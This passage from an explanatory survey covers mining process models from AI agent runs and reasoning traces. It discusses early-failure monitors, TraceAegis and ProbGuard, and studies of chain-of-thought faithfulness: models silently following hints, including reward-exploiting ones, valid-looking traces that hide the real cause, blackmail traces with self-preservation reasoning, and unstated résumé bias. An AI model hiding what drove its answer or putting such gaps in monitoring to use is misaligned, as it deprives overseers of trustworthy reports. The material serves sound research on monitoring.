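Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that could stop failing runs early. Its main rule flags a run when the cycle rate, a measure of how much the run revisits earlier states, passes 0.778. On SWE-agent, the monitor flagged runs 32% of the way through on average and had an F1 of 0.904.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which is different from the precision of a process model. Recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm. Here the precision was 85.9% and the recall was 95.5%.

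A rule that flags every run has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the failure rate, which was 84.3% in the test runs. Its F1 is therefore 0.914, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. The monitor's F1 was slightly lower than that.

The percentages fit a test set of 400 runs, of which 337 failed and 63 succeeded. The monitor would have flagged about 375 of them, 322 failures and 53 successes. Stopping every flagged run would have saved a lot of computing, but it would also have ended 84% of the successful runs. Of the 25 runs the monitor did not flag, 15 failed.

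F1 doesn't count the successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone, so it is a poor measure when most runs fail. AUROC does take them into account. A quarter of the way through the SWE-agent runs, it was 0.66 for features from the automaton and 0.46 for simple statistics. The automaton features therefore give some early signal, but if they were used to compare a failed run with a successful one, they would still rank the successful run as more likely to fail about a third of the time.

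Stricter thresholds are more promising. At a threshold of 0.957, every run the monitor flagged did fail, but it caught only 11.3% of failures, on average 59% of the way through the run. It may mainly have been detecting long runs. SWE-agent failures fall into two clusters, one with long runs (99 steps on average) and a cycle rate of 0.924, the other with short runs (29 steps) and a cycle rate of 0.755. If the cycle rate is the share of steps that return to a state already visited, runs in both clusters visit about seven different states on average, and the difference in cycle rate comes almost entirely from length.

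### When bad runs are rare

Most SWE-agent runs fail, but harmful runs are likely to be rare in ordinary use. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 traces are harmful, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are correct.

If half of the traces were bad, as in ATBench, the same detector would raise 450 alarms, and 400 of them (89%) would be right. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of traces that are bad. For half of the alarms to be right when 2% of traces are bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

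Whether 14% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. An auditor could read the 114 flagged traces instead of all 1,000 and still find 16 of the 20 bad ones. A company that automatically stopped every flagged run would stop 98 harmless ones along with the 16 bad ones, and might lose customers.

### Detectors that use more than the order of steps

*TraceAegis* learns from an agent's normal runs. It divides them into short chains of tool calls, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each chain normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to a referral to orthopaedics. It then flags any new run that contains an unfamiliar chain or breaks one of these conditions, so it checks the content of a run as well as the order of its tool calls.

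In the clinic test, 150 of the abnormal runs used sequences of tools that had already occurred in normal runs, so a directly-follows graph would give no reason to flag them. TraceAegis caught 148 of them when it used DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, while DeepSeek-V3 alone caught 113.

In Liu and colleagues' test, 96.7% of the detector's alarms were right. Their figures are consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, and a false-alarm rate of about 3.3%. If only 2% of runs were abnormal and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 37% of its alarms would be right.

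*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) flags runs that are likely to become unsafe, whether or not they are unusual. Experts specify which states are unsafe, such as a household robot leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A Markov chain learned from earlier runs then estimates the probability that the agent will stay out of those states, and the monitor intervenes if this probability falls too low. In simulated household tasks, prompting the agent again when the monitor intervened reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed.

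Cho and colleagues compared their classifier with their own version of ProbGuard on five logs. ProbGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, and their classifier's from 0.70 to 0.94. ProbGuard relies on experts to define unsafe states, but these logs had no such definitions, so Cho and colleagues treated the activities most associated with failure as unsafe. The comparison therefore shows how ProbGuard performs without that expert knowledge.

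TraceAegis and ProbGuard both work from records of what an agent did. If they were applied to reasoning text, their conditions and unsafe states would have to refer to what the language model wrote. A trace with its steps in the usual order could then pass every check even if it misreported the model's reasons.

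## Whether a mined model can reveal unfaithful reasoning

A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it correctly reports what caused the language model's answer. A mined process model could separate faithful traces from unfaithful ones only if their sequences of steps tended to differ, which they may not. Checking the order of steps can expose a language model that skips its calculation, but not one that writes out a calculation it didn't use.

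### Different computations can produce the same log

A miner's only input is a log of labelled steps. If two systems are equally likely to write any given sequence of steps, their logs differ only by chance, even if the systems arrive at their answers in very different ways. The process models mined from those logs, and any fitness, precision or surprise scores, also differ only by chance. A larger log or a better miner doesn't help, because the logs contain no information that distinguishes the two systems.

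Suppose a prompt asks for 15% of 80 and adds that a professor thinks the answer is 14. One language model ignores the remark, calculates 12 and checks it. Another takes 14 from the remark, then writes a calculation and a check that arrive at 14. Both models' traces could follow the same sequences as the example log, with RPCVA in 50 of 100 traces, RPCA in 25 and so on. The second language model's RPCVA traces would then perfectly fit the reference model from the section on conformance checking, with an alignment cost of 0 and a fitness of 1.

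Conformance checking could rank a trace that states the real cause of an answer below one that omits it. If the second model wrote only "The professor says 14, so the answer is 14", a labeller would probably record RA, which has a fitness of 0.67, lower than that of the trace that leaves out the professor's influence.

Part of this problem comes from the labels. If some traces mention the professor, an analyst can add a "Cite hint" label, and the two logs will no longer look alike. But no labelling scheme can help if the professor is never mentioned. And if two systems write the same *text* with the same probability, nobody can tell them apart by reading or mining that text.

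The argument shows only that identical logs are possible. Experiments are needed to find out how often the text fails to reflect the computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from the same year by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A Verify step written after that point could not change the answer, but in a mined graph it would look the same as one that could.

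### How often models leave out a hint

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a remark that points to one of the answers, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned those hints in less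 than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, not counting one kind of hint that only reordered the options. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace depended on the hint and contained an acknowledgement of this. A second method first searched for keywords such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement, then sent the remaining traces to three other language models.

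| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

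Under Sonnet 4's classifications, the overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For the professor hint, the rate depended heavily on the definition. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor or contained something the panel accepted, but Sonnet 4 classified only about half as presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness rates are not objective properties of a model. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

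DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader criterion, and the hosted model may have changed between the tests. Young also ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, so some models may have switched to the hinted answer by chance. In those cases, a trace that omits the hint would not be unfaithful.

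Detecting unfaithful reasoning also depends on which text the log includes. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young checked the thinking section and the visible answer separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, only the thinking section contained words related to the hint, and in 11.8% neither did. For models with hidden reasoning, a log built from visible answers would miss most of the evidence.

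Trace length may be a structural sign of unfaithfulness. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. Young found no consistent link, but compared each model's typical trace length with its overall rate of unfaithfulness. That comparison doesn't show whether a given model's unfaithful traces are longer than its faithful ones.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test itself. They argue that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text has to compress a computation spread across the whole network. For some models, more than half of the traces that the hint test flagged were faithful by other measures. They also found that models mention hints much more often when given more compute to answer.

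Sampling many traces gives an analyst a similar advantage. If a model mentions a hint in 25% of its traces, and the traces are independent, ten traces have a 94% chance of containing at least one mention. A log of 100 traces could therefore reveal a hint that most of the traces leave out, as long as the labels preserve the mentions.

### A benchmark where a program can check every step

A hint test looks for one missing cause but doesn't check the steps the model wrote. A trace is *valid* if its steps form a correct derivation, whether or not they caused the answer. Ordinary reasoning text is too loose for a program to check validity reliably. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses iGSM, a benchmark of artificial grade-school problems that records which quantities each answer depends on.

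In one problem, every salt marsh has some manatees, every manatee has some organs, and the question is how many organs there are per marsh. Numbers wrap round after 22, so 21 + 18 is 16. A correct solution defines one quantity at a time:

```
w = ilea per manatee              = 18
A = manatees per marsh            = 3 + w = 21
Q = salivary glands per manatee   = A     = 21
m = organs per manatee            = Q + w = 16
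z = organs per marsh              = A * m = 14
```

The checker verifies that the trace defines each symbol before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. If the fourth line were *m* = *A* + *w*, it would still give 16, because *A* and *Q* are both 21. But it would add the number of manatees to the number of ilea, so the checker would reject it.

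Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They tested the main model on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths. The last column below gives the share of invalid traces that pass every check of form and arithmetic and fail only when the checker compares them with the problem.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Of these, invalid only against the problem |
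| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On the longest problems, 750 of 2,376 correct answers had invalid traces. None of these traces was invalid because of an arithmetic error. 352 didn't parse, for example because they used an undefined symbol. Another 377 had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantity in a step. The answer was still correct in 234 of these because the wrong quantity happened to have the right value or give the right result, and in 119 because a later step multiplied the mistake by zero.

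Invalid traces probably lead to correct answers more often in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because only 23 values are possible and multiplication spreads zeros, making about 15% of the answers zero. The 31.6% is therefore not an estimate for other kinds of problem. But the rate was similar in other training runs. A second model had invalid traces for about 32% of its correct answers, and one trained for twice as long had them for 29%.

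The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they shuffled the tokens in the first 10% of the sentences as one block. Because the block had to end at a sentence boundary, this scrambled 21% of the tokens. In another version, they paired each problem with a trace from an unrelated problem.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
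| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models trained on shuffled or unrelated traces never wrote a valid trace. When asked about the bones of a shark, one model wrote about canned peas and chicken wings, then gave the right answer, 11. Its unrelated traces did not contribute to its 82% accuracy, since a model that wrote no trace did better. The first model must have worked out the answers inside the network while writing about something else. Its 82% is an average over mostly short problems, and its accuracy fell to 30% on problems with 11 operations.

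The shuffled traces, by contrast, helped. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times the score of the model without a trace. Text can therefore carry part of a computation without being a correct derivation.

### What a check of step order would miss

Suppose an analyst labels the lines of iGSM traces as Given, Copy, Calculate and Answer. The correct manatee solution becomes Given, Calculate, Copy, Calculate, Calculate, Answer. The version with *A* + *w* gets the same labels, so it fits any process model that allows the correct solution. The trace about canned peas would look like a normal short solution. A shuffled block might stand out because none of the labels fit it, but the well-formed lines after it would look normal.

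Puduppully and colleagues also came close to building the two systems in the equivalence argument. They trained one model on valid traces, and it computes with its trace. They trained a second on traces from other problems with the same number of operations, and it got 81.4% of the familiar problems right but gains nothing from its trace. If the second model reproduced its training traces closely, a pooled log of its sampled traces would contain nearly the same label sequences, at nearly the same rates, as a log from the first. The researchers always took the most probable token instead of sampling, so they didn't test this prediction.

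A check of data dependencies records which earlier results each step uses. For the version with *A* + *w*, it draws an arrow to the number of organs from the number of manatees, but in the correct solution that arrow comes from the salivary glands. Wu and colleagues' *AgentTrails* prototype draws similar arrows between tool calls. The arrows reveal a mistake only if the analyst knows which quantities each step should use. The iGSM generator supplies this information, but for an ordinary prompt someone would have to work it out.

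Where the information exists, the check helps predict wrong answers. At 23 operations, 68% of the invalid traces led to a wrong answer, compared with 6% of the valid ones. A valid trace can still lead to a wrong answer because the checker tests which quantities a step uses but not how it combines them. In one such case, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

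The absence of unnecessary steps in a mined graph is not reliable evidence that a model plans which quantities it needs, although earlier researchers interpreted iGSM traces that way. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its 15-operation traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

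They also kept the text of each problem and changed only the question. In a version of the benchmark with more irrelevant information, the share of the original model's correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps belonged to the solution of the old question. The model had at least partly learned to calculate towards the quantity that training questions always asked about, which looks like planning when the question asks for that quantity.

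### A valid trace can still be unfaithful

None of this measures faithfulness, as Puduppully and colleagues point out. A valid trace can be unfaithful, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by describing a correct method it hadn't used. An invalid trace can also be faithful. If a network read the number of manatees where it should have read the number of salivary glands, a trace containing *A* + *w* would accurately report what the network did, even though the derivation is wrong.

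Validity depends on the text and the problem, so a program can check it without running the language model. Faithfulness also depends on whether the answer would have changed under other conditions, such as without the hint or with a different fourth line. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer a reasoning mechanism from the properties of traces without testing such changes.

### When the model has to write its work down

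A strong argument against the pessimistic reading of these results is that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to store intermediate results in the text and read them back, so the text must contain some of the computation, even if it doesn't describe all of it. Most faithfulness tests don't require this, because their hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing about them.

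The evaluation organisation METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that the models could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer directly, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser.

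The researchers also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing any reasoning. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to work out this way. Only three of those traces plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor mentioned using it, and those three might have been labelling mistakes. A language model that read the traces without seeing the clues detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had not.

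METR's definition of faithfulness is looser than the one in the hint experiments. A trace that does the clue's calculation but attributes it to a dream would still count as faithful. When the researchers required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models often failed even on complex clues. The researchers also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may have made the models more open about the clues, although the main results held when the researchers made a moderate effort to get the models to hide their reasoning.

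In a 2026 replication of earlier work on Google's Gemini models, Dhoot found the same contrast in 11 models from six developers. With a simple hint, every model silently followed it more often than it would have chosen that answer anyway. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With a hint that required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points. (For GPT-5.5, the judge probably read summaries of the reasoning, which may have dropped some mentions.)

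Dhoot notes that low rates of silent following on complex hints could mean either that the models can't decode such hints silently or that they are less inclined to follow them. Dhoot therefore also measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode various hints. One hint told the model to multiply 381 by 350 and use the remainder after dividing by 4 to choose the answer. Most of the models needed to write out multiplications like this, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. So a task that forces one model to show its work may not force another to, and stronger models can do more of the work silently.

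Dhoot also found that models often wrote out their decoding when they didn't need to, and no model left it out in more than 30% of cases on any task. This is encouraging, but further training could remove the habit, so it offers less protection than if the models needed to write out their decoding.

A model can also need its trace even when the trace is incorrect. The iGSM model trained with 30% of its sentences shuffled needed its trace on 15-operation problems, but none of its traces on those problems were valid.

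This evidence supports reading the traces much more than mining them. METR's detector read the full text. In the trace about the dream, the calculation shows where the answer came from, but a labeller would record it as Implement, like any other calculation. When a model has to write its work down, the evidence is mostly in the numbers and facts it writes, which labelling discards.

### Resampling after a chosen step

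The most direct way to test whether a written step matters is to change it and see what happens. Macar and colleagues cut a trace just before a chosen sentence, have the model continue it 100 times, and keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. They measure the sentence's effect by comparing the distribution of the model's final decisions in these continuations with the distribution when the original sentence stays in place.

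Models often restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, which can make an important sentence look unimportant. So the researchers also resampled until the idea stayed out of the whole trace. They did this for 20 blackmail traces from each of four models. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had an effect of only 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where 0 means no change. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove.

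The replacement text has to come from the model. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into blackmail traces, a quarter had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of sentences the model had produced at that point. The handwritten sentences also barely changed the final decision. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that the reasoning text doesn't matter.

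Resampling can test whether following an arrow in a mined graph affects the answer. In the example log, an analyst could take a trace that has reached its first calculation and sample several hundred continuations, some of which would go to Verify and others straight to Answer. Because every continuation starts from identical text, only the random choice of tokens decides which path each one takes. If the answers are right more often after Verify, writing the check helps from that point. The same comparison across a normal log would mix the effect of checking with differences between the calculations before it.

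A sentence in a reasoning trace can correlate strongly with the answer but have little effect on it. In the experiment on job candidates, "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a "no" 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. The arrow from that sentence to a rejection would still be one of the strongest in the mined graph.

Macar and colleagues also studied traces that don't mention a hint the model was given. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a set of MMLU questions, each 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without it. For 40 questions, the hint raised the share of answers that matched it by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed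 by the first part of that trace, and let it finish.

The more of the trace Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The text therefore passed on the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, rather than making the model decide on the answer first and then invent a justification. So a monitor may not find any single false sentence.

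*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes information that travels from the prompt to the answer through the written steps from information that takes a direct shortcut. In the transplant experiment, at least part of the hint's influence went through the written steps, because the text still had an effect after the hint was gone. The paper also describes training methods that push more of the information through the text, which made shortcuts and reward hacking easier to see in the traces.

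The job-candidate experiment shows something similar for bias. Macar and colleagues gave each résumé names that suggested different ethnicities and genders, and sampled 500 traces for each version. The traces virtually never mentioned ethnicity or gender. But the kinds of sentence in the traces accounted for, on average, 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. This was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The percentage comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the resampling.

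The main drawback of resampling is the amount of computation it requires. The average ThinkARM trace has 274 sentences, so generating 100 continuations to test each sentence would take 27,400 in total. A mined graph could reduce this number by showing where traces branch, so that the analyst tests only those points.

### Mining traces with and without a hint

The hinted traces of Macar and colleagues did differ structurally in one way, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often. If labeled with ThinkARM's categories, a log of hinted traces might therefore have fewer Monitor events and fewer returns to earlier steps. The two methods could therefore be combined by mining one log of traces written with a hint and another of traces written without it. No study seems to have done this yet, so the proposal below is untested.

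1. **Choose the questions.** Use a first round of samples to find questions on which the hint changes the answer reasonably often, then discard those samples.
2. **Sample under three prompts.** Draw several hundred traces of each question with the hint, with no hint, and with an irrelevant remark of similar length. The irrelevant remark shows how much any added sentence changes the traces.
3. **Label without the prompt.** The labeller should not know which prompt produced a trace, and a program should remove explicit mentions of the hint first. Otherwise the labeller might treat the same sentence differently in the two logs.
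4. **Measure the difference.** Mine logs of equal size and compare how often each transition and variant occurs, not just which arrows exist.
5. **Test it against chance.** Randomly reassign the traces of each question to the two logs, recalculate the difference, and repeat this several thousand times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, it is significant at the usual 5% level.

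Detecting a drop from 50% to 35% in the share of traces with a Monitor event on one question would take about 170 traces per prompt, by the same calculation as for comparing two versions of a model. Detecting a drop from 50% to 45% would take nearly 1,600.

The analyst should also run the same test on simple counts of each label. Macar and colleagues found the change in "Wait" by counting the word, and their résumé analysis considered only whether a kind of sentence appeared, not where. Mining would be worth the extra work only if the order of steps revealed a difference that the counts did not.

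This design partly avoids the equivalence argument, because two systems that write the same traces for one prompt may respond differently when the prompt changes. A clear difference between the logs would show that the hint changes how the model writes its reasoning, but not which traces are unfaithful, because some hinted traces acknowledge the hint and others reach an answer that the model would have given anyway. The analyst could repeat the comparison using only traces that never mention the hint, but those may differ from the rest in other ways.

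Finding no difference would be even harder to interpret. A model might call a job candidate's previous role "too senior" in a biased trace and "relevant experience" in another. ThinkARM would probably label both sentences Analyze, so the two logs could match while the decisions differed. The design is therefore better at detecting a hint that makes a model stop reconsidering than a hint that changes which facts it mentions. It also requires the analyst to guess the hidden influence in advance, since the test covers only what the prompts vary.
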